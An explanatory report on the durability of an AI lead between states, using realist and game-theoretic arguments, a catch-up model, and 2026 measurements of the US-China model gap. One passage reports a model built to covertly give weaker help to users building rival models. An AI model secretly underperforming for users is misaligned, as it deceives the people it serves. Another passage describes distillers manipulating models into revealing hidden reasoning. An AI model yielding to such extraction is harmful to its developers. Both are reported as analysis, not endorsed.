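# How long an AI-driven lead would last, and whether a temporary leader would keep its agreements

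## What are an AI lead, a decisive advantage and the shadow of the future?

An AI lead is the gap, in capability or time, between the most advanced AI developer or country and the next one. Some writers on AI and international security fear that a large enough lead would let a state ignore agreements it made when it was weaker, because nobody could punish it for doing so. Whether it would ignore them depends partly on how long it expects to stay ahead. Research on how long a lead would last comes mostly from economics and forecasting, and research on how the leading state would behave comes from international relations and game theory.

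Suppose the main spacefaring states agree not to appropriate the resources of the Moon, the asteroids or the other planets. (The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already prohibits national appropriation.) When they sign, no state can mine there at scale, so each gives up little in exchange for restraining the others. Decades later, AI systems in one of these states design its rockets, run its factories and steer its mining robots. That state can reach the richest asteroids years before anyone else and keep other countries' craft away from them. The other signatories protest, but they have no ships to send and no threat on Earth that would deter its government. Would that state still keep the agreement?

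People who expect very fast AI progress take this kind of story seriously. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note on what might follow the first artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the work humans do), suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly be able to seize control of space resources alone and block everyone else from following. Forethought calls this speculative, and the note opens with a less dramatic possibility, in which competitors soon catch up and governments cope calmly. This report calls the state or bloc that is ahead the leader, and one that is trying to catch up a follower. The space story has very different implications depending on whether the followers are five years behind or can never arrive.

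### The realist argument

Realism is the school of international relations that explains the behaviour of states mainly by the power each holds relative to the others. Realists start from what they call anarchy, by which they mean only that no government stands above governments to enforce a promise. Their answer to the space question is short:

1. Agreements between states reflect the balance of power at the time the states make them.
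2. A decisive shift of power towards one state takes away the others' means of punishing a breach.
3. So the strongest state keeps only those agreements that still suit it.

The best-known text for the first step is *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), by the political scientist John Mearsheimer. It defines institutions as sets of rules that stipulate how states should cooperate and compete, and argues that these rules are basically "a reflection of the distribution of power in the world". In his account, the great powers write the rules out of self-interest, and each state then chooses whether to obey them. His example was NATO, which he saw as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat. He concluded that after the Soviet collapse, NATO had to either disappear or rebuild itself around the new distribution of power. It has since grown from sixteen members to thirty-two.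 This growth could be read as the rebuilding he described or as the institution surviving a change in power, so the case doesn't clearly support either realists or their critics.

The second step also has a basis in Mearsheimer's article. He saw no mechanism for punishing an aggressor in international politics except the possible self-interest of third parties. In the space story, only that self-interest restrains the signatories at first. Each holds back because the others would have both the motive and the means to respond. After the shift, the others still have the motive but no longer have the means.

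Realists still accept that states keep agreements. Mearsheimer granted that rivals strike deals, citing Cold War arms control agreements. On his account, such deals are possible when they roughly match the distribution of power and satisfy each side's concerns about cheating. Problems arise when the distribution of power changes but the terms of the deal stay the same.

Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, wrote that there is no international law where there is "neither community of interests nor balance of power" (quoted in E-International Relations' *E.H. Carr, Hans J. Morgenthau, and International Law*). Read strictly, this is a weaker claim than the three-step argument, because law disappears only when both are missing. A leader that has destroyed the balance of power might still keep a rule because it shares an interest in it with everyone else. For instance, a mining power might want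 orderly claims, or orbits free of the debris that a fight would leave. The realist conclusion therefore depends on the leader's interests, both now and in later years.

### The premise that realists leave unstated

If a leader "keeps only what suits it", the agreements it keeps depend on how far ahead its government looks. If it looks one year ahead, taking the asteroids suits it very well. If it looks thirty years ahead and expects the followers to have equally good machines in five, it must plan for twenty-five years among states that can contest its claims, retaliate against its trade, and take whatever it did not reach in time. By then it may also want those states to accept the old rule again, despite having broken it.

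So we can't conclude that the leader will take the asteroids just because nobody can punish it now. We also have to assume that it expects its advantage to last. A government that wrongly believes its lead is permanent will still act as if it were, and the followers' eventual recovery will come too late to deter it.

Mearsheimer argued that selfishness pays in the long term as well as the short, because a state that loses in the short run may not survive to see the long run. This gives a threatened state a good reason to discount the future, but it doesn't fit a leader that nobody can touch, which is safe for now and has most to fear from the years after the others catch up. Yet his wider theory implies that such a leader could still break its agreements. He held that no state can be sure of another's intentions, and that every state therefore tries to gain as much relative power as it can.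 A leader that thinks like this, and sees the followers coming, may seize the asteroids precisely because its time is short. Denying the premise about duration thus removes the realists' reason for predicting a breach, but gives no reason to predict that the leader will keep its word.

### Model capability, deployed power and domination

Much of the writing on AI races does not distinguish between the different meanings of "lead". The narrowest is a lead in model capability, where one developer's best system can do things that the next-best developer's cannot. A company's lead becomes a state's lead only to the extent that the state can direct the company or use its systems. Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of AI project to become a de facto world government, because the company's own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can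 take it over by force.

A lead in AI capability is different from a lead in deployed economic or military power, because turning a model's abilities into launch sites, robots, weapons and trained operators takes materials and time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) surveys expert predictions and describes a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect this conversion to go quickly. The paper splits their reasoning into three stages. First, AI systems take over AI research, so the gap between the leader and the rest keeps widening. Second, the leader uses its AI to build things that upset the military balance, such as missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or very large drone swarms. Third, it uses that superiority to neutralise its opponents. A state could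 complete the first stage but stall at the second, in which case it would have the world's best models but only ordinary military power.

The value of a lead in AI models depends on the first stage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whom Amadori and colleagues quote, argued that a lead of mere months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each advance speeds up the next. Without one, a few months' lead in software gives a state very little extra steel or rocket fuel.

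A decisive strategic advantage is the most extreme form of lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His definition, as Mateusz quotes it in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, is "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz argues that being much more powerful than an opponent is not enough, and points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the stronger side failed to get the political outcome it wanted. The post's starker example is North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal. Its inhabitants have stone-age technology and have met outsiders' attempts at contact with violence, yet no modern state has imposed its will on them by means it found morally acceptable.

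These cases are good evidence about ruling people who resist, but poor evidence about breaking agreements. (North Sentinel is the weaker case, as Mateusz partly concedes, because no state has much to gain there.) Seizing an asteroid, for example, only requires getting there and keeping others off, because nobody lives on it. A state can need far less power to break a particular agreement without punishment than to run the world, and how much it needs varies by agreement. Mateusz also describes intermediate advantages, such as one that would win a major war but with sizable losses, or one that improves the leader's bargaining position without letting it dictate the terms. A leader with such an advantage might get away with seizing space resources and still be unable to make its rivals stop building AI.

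### Momentary and permanent advantage

Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the rivals and the date. The Effective Altruism Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. The entry adds that domination may require being able to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. On that stricter reading, a temporary decisive strategic advantage is close to a contradiction, because a state does not fully dominate rivals that will be able to attack it in five years.

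Bostrom's own wording allows for a temporary advantage. "Sufficient to enable" describes an ability, which a state could have for eighteen months, leave unused and then lose. The advantage would become permanent if the state decided to use it to stop its followers' progress. Amadori and colleagues describe a holder fixing its position for good by forcibly stopping all other AI programmes, through threats or military action. Bostrom calls the kind of order that could result a singleton, a world with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written more mildly of a "temporary lead" that its holder could turn into a "durable advantage".

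How long a lead lasts therefore depends on how fast the followers learn, which the leader can influence only to a degree, and on whether the leader is able and willing to stop them. According to Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, the strong race scenario separately assumes that beyond some point the leader can hold or widen its lead indefinitely. Realists make the same assumption without stating it, and anyone who makes it needs evidence for it, just as they do for fast progress.

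A temporary leader is a state that is strong enough to break some agreement without being punished for the time being, but that cannot or will not stop the others from catching up. The realist argument holds as stated for a permanent leader, because no other state could punish it later. Only Morgenthau's community of interests, or the leader's own scruples, would keep the asteroids open to other states. A temporary leader also faces the prospect of dealing later with states that have regained their strength.

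### The shadow of the future

Political scientists call the weight of such later dealings the shadow of the future. The phrase comes from Robert Axelrod, who asked in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) how self-interested players could come to cooperate without an authority forcing them to. He mainly used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both end up worse off if both cheat than if both cooperate. If the players meet only once, each therefore has reason to cheat. If they expect to meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting, a player who cheats today may lose the other's cooperation for a long time, which can outweigh the immediate gain. The shadow is long when the players are likely to meet again and care about what happens then, and short when either of them expects the dealings to end.

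Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane applied the idea to states in their 1985 article "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy". They argued that the shadow of the future works best when governments have long time horizons, the stakes are similar from one round to the next, and each side learns reliably and quickly what the other has done. The space story fits the last condition well, because a mining fleet is hard to hide, but it fits the condition about stakes poorly. If one grab secures most of what is worth having, the later rounds are small by comparison, and the fear of losing them restrains the leader less.

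Mearsheimer counted this article among the key works of liberal institutionalism, the school that expects rules to help self-interested states cooperate, but he objected that the school offered little on security. He argued that military power can shift quickly, so a state that cheats may get the chance to defeat its victim decisively. After such a defeat, neither side has future rounds to consider. The objection is strong if a leader's advantage is permanent or the leader can make it so, but much weaker if the followers survive and recover, because the two sides will then deal with each other again.

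Axelrod's players can answer a breach in the very next round, whereas a follower in the space story has to wait until it has caught up. The longer the lead, the later the punishment and the less a government will care about it today. A government that expects to lead for two years therefore has more to fear from breaking an agreement than one that expects to lead for forty, because after forty years the punishment would fall on later governments.

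Two questions remain. Will an AI lead last? And if the leader expects the followers to catch up, will it keep its agreements for that reason, or take what it can while it is ahead?

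## How do rivals catch up with an AI leader?

Followers catch up with an AI leader by doing their own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge and technology from the leader. Diffusion happens through published papers, released models, copied outputs, new hires and theft. Most of the recent evidence concerns American leaders and Chinese followers. Much of it comes from American AI companies, which have a commercial interest in keeping Chinese competitors away from their models and from advanced chips.

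### Own research and published ideas

A follower that learned nothing from anyone could still improve by training larger models, running experiments and keeping what worked. Its main constraint would be compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to develop AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on US-China competition, describes Chinese laboratories as having world-class researchers but too few chips. It argues that better algorithms can't make up for the shortage, because finding them takes many experiments, all of which use compute.

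Following may still be cheaper than leading. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites an argument by Brundage and Werner that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns. If each new step costs more than the one before, the leader's next step will cost more than the follower's.

The follower also doesn't have to rediscover what the leader has published. Schneider and Mittelsteadt wrote in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* (2023) that researchers could get close to the frontier just by reading open-access papers. They thought algorithms were much easier to copy than manufactured goods. Chinese firms had struggled to turn blueprints into a commercial jet, but had competed with anyone in software industries such as social media. A leader can make copying harder by publishing less, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to push companies towards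 secrecy.

Even a secretive leader reveals some information when it releases a product. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not disclose the training method. Competitors still learned that the approach worked and roughly how much it improved results in maths and coding. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Followers can use this kind of information to decide where to direct their compute and to avoid some dead ends, but they still have to work out the method. R1 is an imperfect example because the US government says that DeepSeek trained it partly on the outputs of American models.

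### Open-weight models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Some developers publish them, and anyone with enough chips can then run the model, study it and train it further. Published weights are the easiest way for a follower to catch up, since they provide a finished model for free.

Schneider and Mittelsteadt expected open models to do more than anything else to even out the competition, because China and the West would have equal access to the best models if those were developed openly. So far, the best models have not been open. The leading American companies sell access to their strongest models but don't release the weights. Chinese laboratories have often published theirs, but Anthropic observed in May 2026 that they too were starting to keep their best models private. Open weights therefore allow a follower to at least match the best published model.

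### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions, and a competitor can do the same with a model it doesn't own. The competitor opens accounts, sends thousands of prompts aimed at one skill, such as writing code, and trains its own model on the answers. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

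Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. MiniMax was responsible for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

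The reported scale grew during the year. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), an aggregator's summary of Anthropic's September disclosure, describes one Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges, over nine times the February total. The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy.

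Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a response to the February accusations, pointed out that it is harder to say how much the copying helped. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of those exchanges, which is tiny next to the trillions of words in a large model's training data. But developers use such answers in the last stages of training, where the datasets are much smaller and quality matters more. The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek also conflict. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and the first version of R1 had been public since January 2025. Distillation probably helped the followers, but these sources don't establish that it was the core of their progress.

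The leaders' defences changed considerably in the second half of 2026, mostly to protect the models' reasoning. A reasoning model works through a task in a long internal record before it answers, and the user sees at most a summary. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described a campaign since early July to extract these records. The operators had manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking any encryption or entering a database.

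OpenAI has also tested how much a model's hidden reasoning helps a rival copy it. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement OpenAI made in November, the company trained two copies of the same student model, one on a stronger model's complete reasoning and the other on the summaries and final answers that ordinary users see. The student trained on the complete reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. This is a good reason to hide the reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the other student learned from the summaries and final answers.

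OpenAI now bans whole networks of linked accounts, which by its own count amounts to thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. On its newest models, Anthropic allows only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or a linked account, to read it. This makes it harder for a banned distiller to continue from a new account. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave an early estimate that the company's new methods had cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure used, which is the number of reasoning tokens (small pieces of text) that distillers extract.

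A cut of that size in harvested reasoning may slow the followers by a much smaller proportion. They may have been taking far more than they needed, and they can turn to sources the companies don't control. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singled out the purchase of other people's conversations with the models, which is harder to stop than a direct attack.

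Stronger defences can also hurt the leader, because a company that depends on selling its models will lose customers' trust if it degrades the answers too far. The American agencies advise companies to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copier trains on worse data. Anthropic tried a similar approach against developers who use its models as research assistants. It built Claude Fable 5 to give users weaker help, without telling them, when they were developing rival frontier models, as Willison (2026) noted when the model came out. Researchers and developers accused the company of secret sabotage. Anthropic then withdrew the covert part of the policy, according to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

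Distillation is also limited because rivals can query only the models that outsiders are allowed to use. If a leader kept its best model for its own research, as it might during an intelligence explosion, rivals could use distillation to catch up only with the last model it had released.

### Staff moves and theft

People who move to a rival laboratory bring what they know, including the failed experiments that papers usually leave out. Schneider and Mittelsteadt described Chinese firms offering top researchers salaries in the millions, or hiring them at research offices in the San Francisco Bay Area. But each person knows only part of how a frontier model works, that knowledge goes out of date within months, and the leader can usually match the salary.

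A thief could steal a model's weights or its algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods used to build it. Stolen weights give the thief a working copy of one model. Stolen methods take longer to use, because the thief has to train a model with them, but they also help with later models. They are probably also harder to protect. Weights are very large files, so a company can watch for them leaving its network, whereas a description of a useful method can fit in a short message.

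A 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, has become the usual reference on securing model weights. It defines five levels of security, and a company at the fifth could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Amodei conceded in 2023 that Anthropic would not withstand such an operation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that AI companies were generally believed to be at level two or three, and that reaching level four or five would be very hard to do with quick fixes over a few months. Their estimate is more than a year old and reports a general belief, not an audit. The companies have had time and good reason to improve since then, but moving up two levels would be a large achievement.

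### Chips, and what a thief can do with a stolen model

A follower can also narrow the gap by getting more chips. The US restricts exports to China of the most advanced chips and of the machines that make them, and Anthropic describes several ways round the rules. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The rules cover the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to cover remote access too, but by May the Senate had not passed it.

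Chinese manufacturers have found it harder to make such chips at home. In 2023 Schneider and Mittelsteadt thought that, unless export controls tightened, China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. The controls did tighten. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A single Huawei chip compares much better with a single Nvidia chip, but a follower needs a large total amount of computing power to train and run frontier models. Even a follower that uses distillation needs a minimum amount of compute to train on the leading model's answers.

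The same shortage of chips would limit a rival that stole a model, because running an advanced model for many users, or as a large team of AI researchers, takes many chips. Anthropic cites a study in which the US would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington enforced tighter controls. If a Chinese laboratory then stole the best American model, both countries would have AI workers of the same quality, but the US could run roughly eleven times as many. In research or weapons design, that could matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

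The thief also needs the skill to run the model on its own hardware and then improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that this obstacle will shrink, because AI systems can supply some of the expertise, including advice on hosting a stolen model. Improving the model would still be harder than running it. The theft may bring the thief level with the leader, but unless its own research is as fast as the leader's, it will fall behind again and have to steal the next model to catch up.

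### Do theft and imitation rule out a decisive lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use several of these channels to argue that a decisive strategic advantage is less likely than supporters of an AI race suppose. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. They suggest that AI at level 30 might dominate AI at level 15, but that there may be no level at which AI dominates AI one level below. A leader would therefore need to be far ahead, and they doubt that it could be, because followers can distil its models and determined states can steal its weights. A state that feared domination might also sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles, which would slow the leader without advancing the follower.

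They say none of this is conclusive. Companies may use AI to secure their systems, and nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

Theft also takes time. Suppose a follower needs three months to steal a model, get it running and put it to use. It ends up one level behind if AI advances one level every three months, but fifteen levels behind if AI advances five levels a month. Fifteen levels is the gap Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use in their example of what a decisive advantage might take. Their argument is therefore strong when progress is steady but weak during an intelligence explosion. They reply that an explosion would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage. That is a reason for the leader not to want an explosion, but it doesn't help the follower catch up.

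The argument from theft and imitation also applies much more to models than to deployed power. A follower with a stolen model and a tenth of the leader's chips has caught up in models but not in deployed power. A state that steals a new model every year will never be far behind for long, but it could be well behind for some months of each year. Theft and imitation are therefore good evidence against a permanent lead in models at present levels of security, but much weaker evidence against a temporary one.

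### Gan's catch-up model

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a small mathematical model of how long catching up would take, combining the follower's own research with diffusion. The model measures AI capability on an index, with G as the gap between leader and follower. Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, to its capability, and diffusion closes a share, δ (delta), of the remaining gap. The follower's capability therefore grows by a + δG per month.

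Now suppose the leader halts, with a gap of G₀ at that moment. The catch-up time follows in four steps:

1. The gap shrinks at the follower's speed, so dG/dt = −(a + δG).
2. Let H = G + a/δ. Then dH/dt = −δH, which means that H decays exponentially at the rate δ.
3. Going back to the gap itself, G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
4. The follower has caught up when G(t) = 0. Solving for the time gives T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

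The number u is the ratio of the progress the follower is getting from diffusion to the progress it is getting from its own research when the leader halts. If u is 4, diffusion is contributing four times as much as the follower's own research.

In Gan's main example the follower has a backward-looking gap of six months, meaning that the leader had the follower's present capability six months ago. It seems natural to expect the follower to reach a halted leader in six more months. In the example it takes twelve. With own research held constant, this corresponds to u of about 3.9 and δ of about 0.13, and putting those values into the formula gives the following course:

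| Months after the leader halts | Share of the original gap left | Closed per month by diffusion | Closed per month by own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 13.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 59% | 7.8% | 3.4% |
| 6 | 31% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 9 | 12% | 1.7% | 3.4% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Diffusion fades because the leader has stopped advancing, so the follower has less and less left to learn from it. By the end, the follower relies only on its own research and advances at a fifth of its original speed.

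The six and twelve months are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Working backwards from them, Gan finds that diffusion would have to supply about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. The share would be 94 percent if the follower were four months behind and still needed twelve to catch up, and 58 percent if it were eight months behind. Nobody has measured this share directly, so the example shows how a catch-up time can be twice the backward-looking gap, but it isn't evidence that this is true of any real country.

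The doubling also requires a follower whose own research is weak. Gan's fuller version of the model includes growing compute and better AI that speeds up research. In that version, a follower that keeps pace through its own research, without any diffusion, catches a halted leader in six months. One with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. All of these followers start six months behind, so the size of the gap alone does not determine how long a leader can halt before being caught.

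The fuller version also gives a rough estimate of how much time the defences described above could gain a leader. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. Since distillation is only one channel of diffusion, even stopping it completely might gain the leader less than those three months. Theft doesn't fit the equation well, because a stolen model would close most of the gap at once rather than a fixed share of it each month.

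### When a follower can overtake

If the leader keeps moving at speed v, the gap G changes at the rate v − a − δG and drifts towards (v − a)/δ, the size at which these terms cancel. When v is greater than a, that size is above zero, so the follower never draws level. When the two speeds are equal, the gap shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In both cases, a follower about to draw level has almost nothing left to learn from the leader, so it could overtake only through its own research, which is no faster than the leader's. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes, unless the leader reaches its final goal first.

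In Gan's scenario, the leader stays ahead indefinitely if it keeps about 0.86 percent of its compute on capability research. This threshold is low partly because, at equal capability, the follower's own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Gan also assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed of progress, so a leader can give up most of its compute and lose a much smaller share of its speed. If the leader keeps 0.5 percent on capability research and puts a quarter of its compute into safety research, the follower overtakes it after about twenty months.

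A leader can stay in first place while its lead shrinks. Gan's formulas imply that a leader moving at a steady speed v ends up with a catch-up time of ln(v/a)/δ, where a is the follower's own pace. With the values in the table, a leader that slowed to twice the follower's own pace would never lose first place, but its catch-up time would fall from twelve months to about five.

Taken literally, then, no follower in the model catches a leader running at full speed. A lead can still be temporary in the sense that matters for agreements, because a follower doesn't need equal AI to punish a breach. In the asteroid story, the other signatories need spacecraft good enough to contest a claim, and they may get these while their best models are still six months behind. The leader also doesn't fully control which side of the threshold it is on. A follower can speed up its research by building enough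 chip factories, and diminishing returns can slow the leader's.

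## How large is the AI lead now?

In 2026 the best Chinese AI models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, according to the more careful measurements. Some news reports put the gap at a few weeks, and others give a percentage so small that the gap seems almost closed. The figures differ mainly because they come from different tests and use different units.

### Epoch AI's index

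Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, Epoch took the best Chinese model then available and measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. Up to December 2025, this backward-looking gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen, and every model at the frontier was American. The fourteen-month gap refers to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

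A gap measured this way grows by one day every day until a Chinese laboratory releases something better, then drops suddenly. The lead therefore looks small just after such a release and large just before the next one.

Epoch AI also compares open-weight with closed models. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese with American models, because almost all the leading Chinese models are open and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch found that the best open models were four months behind on average between January and late May 2026. Its October 2025 analysis had put the gap at three months.

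These figures look much better for the followers than the seven months above, but much of the difference comes from a more lenient test. Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the gap for 2026 would be six months.

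The gap in points provides a third estimate. It averaged eight points in 2026, up from about seven in the earlier analysis. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is almost seven months of progress. The same data can therefore support a gap of four, six or seven months. Open models don't appear to have been catching up between the two analyses by any of these measures, though the apparent widening is too small to mean much.

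Epoch's researchers warn that their estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased models.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, uses some tests that developers can't see in advance. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

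CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. This puts the models on a common scale even if they have not all taken the same tests. Epoch's index uses a similar method.

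CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported results level with those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests explains the difference. In competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, but both were close to full marks, so these tests could show little difference between them. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent, and on a partly private test of abstract reasoning they scored 46 and 79 percent.

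CAISI belongs to the government of one of the two competitors, which is a reason for caution about its findings. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not drop the ones that favoured DeepSeek. It also reported that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

CAISI's next evaluation found a smaller gap. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July, CAISI (2026) judged that this Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a gap of four months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two newer models. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than even Opus 4.6.

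### Why percentages make the gap look smaller

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percent in March. According to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), the two models were Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 1,503 points on a leaderboard, and Dola-Seed-2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance.

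The previous year's Index used Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the 2026 scores appear to come from the same leaderboard. As with chess ratings, only the differences between scores are meaningful. A lead of 2.7 percent is about 40 points, which implies that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. The percentage lead depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the lead to 1.6 percent without changing voters' preferences. The 56 percent preference is a real result, but it reflects which answers people like, and many of their questions may be too easy to show which model is more capable.

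Other percentages have similar problems. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called that the lowest on record, although Stanford had reported 1.7 percent for February 2025. Records on different leaderboards have little to do with each other, and none of these percentages measures how many months the follower needs to catch up.

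### Kimi K3

The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published the next day, declared the American advantage over in its headline but added that newer American models might restore some of it. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that in late 2022 some experts had put the lead at three years or more, and that it now seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks.

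Moonshot's own tests supported this view. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest of the three, on only 12. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, pointed out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out tasks in many steps as an agent. None tested cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems Moonshot had left out, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old American model.

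The analyst then estimated K3's backward-looking gap on two indexes. One is from the testing company Artificial Analysis and gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The other is Epoch's index, on which K3's score was preliminary. For each index, the analyst compared K3 with the American models just above and just below it, then compared smooth trend lines through each country's best models.

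| Index | Gap from neighbouring models | Gap from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

In the same week, K3 was a few weeks behind by Artificial Analysis's measure and half a year behind by Epoch's. It had nearly caught up at the kinds of work that Artificial Analysis favours, but not across the wider range of abilities that Epoch's index covers. Epoch's index is probably more relevant to a government that wants to know whether a rival could match its scientists or weapons designers. A company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably prefer Artificial Analysis's measure.

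The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in K3's preliminary score of 155.5, which had a 90 percent confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch's scores from May, the American frontier was at the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and at the top in late April 2026. K3 could therefore have been about three to seven months behind.

*On Kimi K3 Its Capabilities and Related Discontents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, which suggests that K3 was roughly as capable as one would have expected a Chinese model to be in July. A joint British and American evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that K3 was well below the leading American models in cybersecurity, though better than GLM-5.2.

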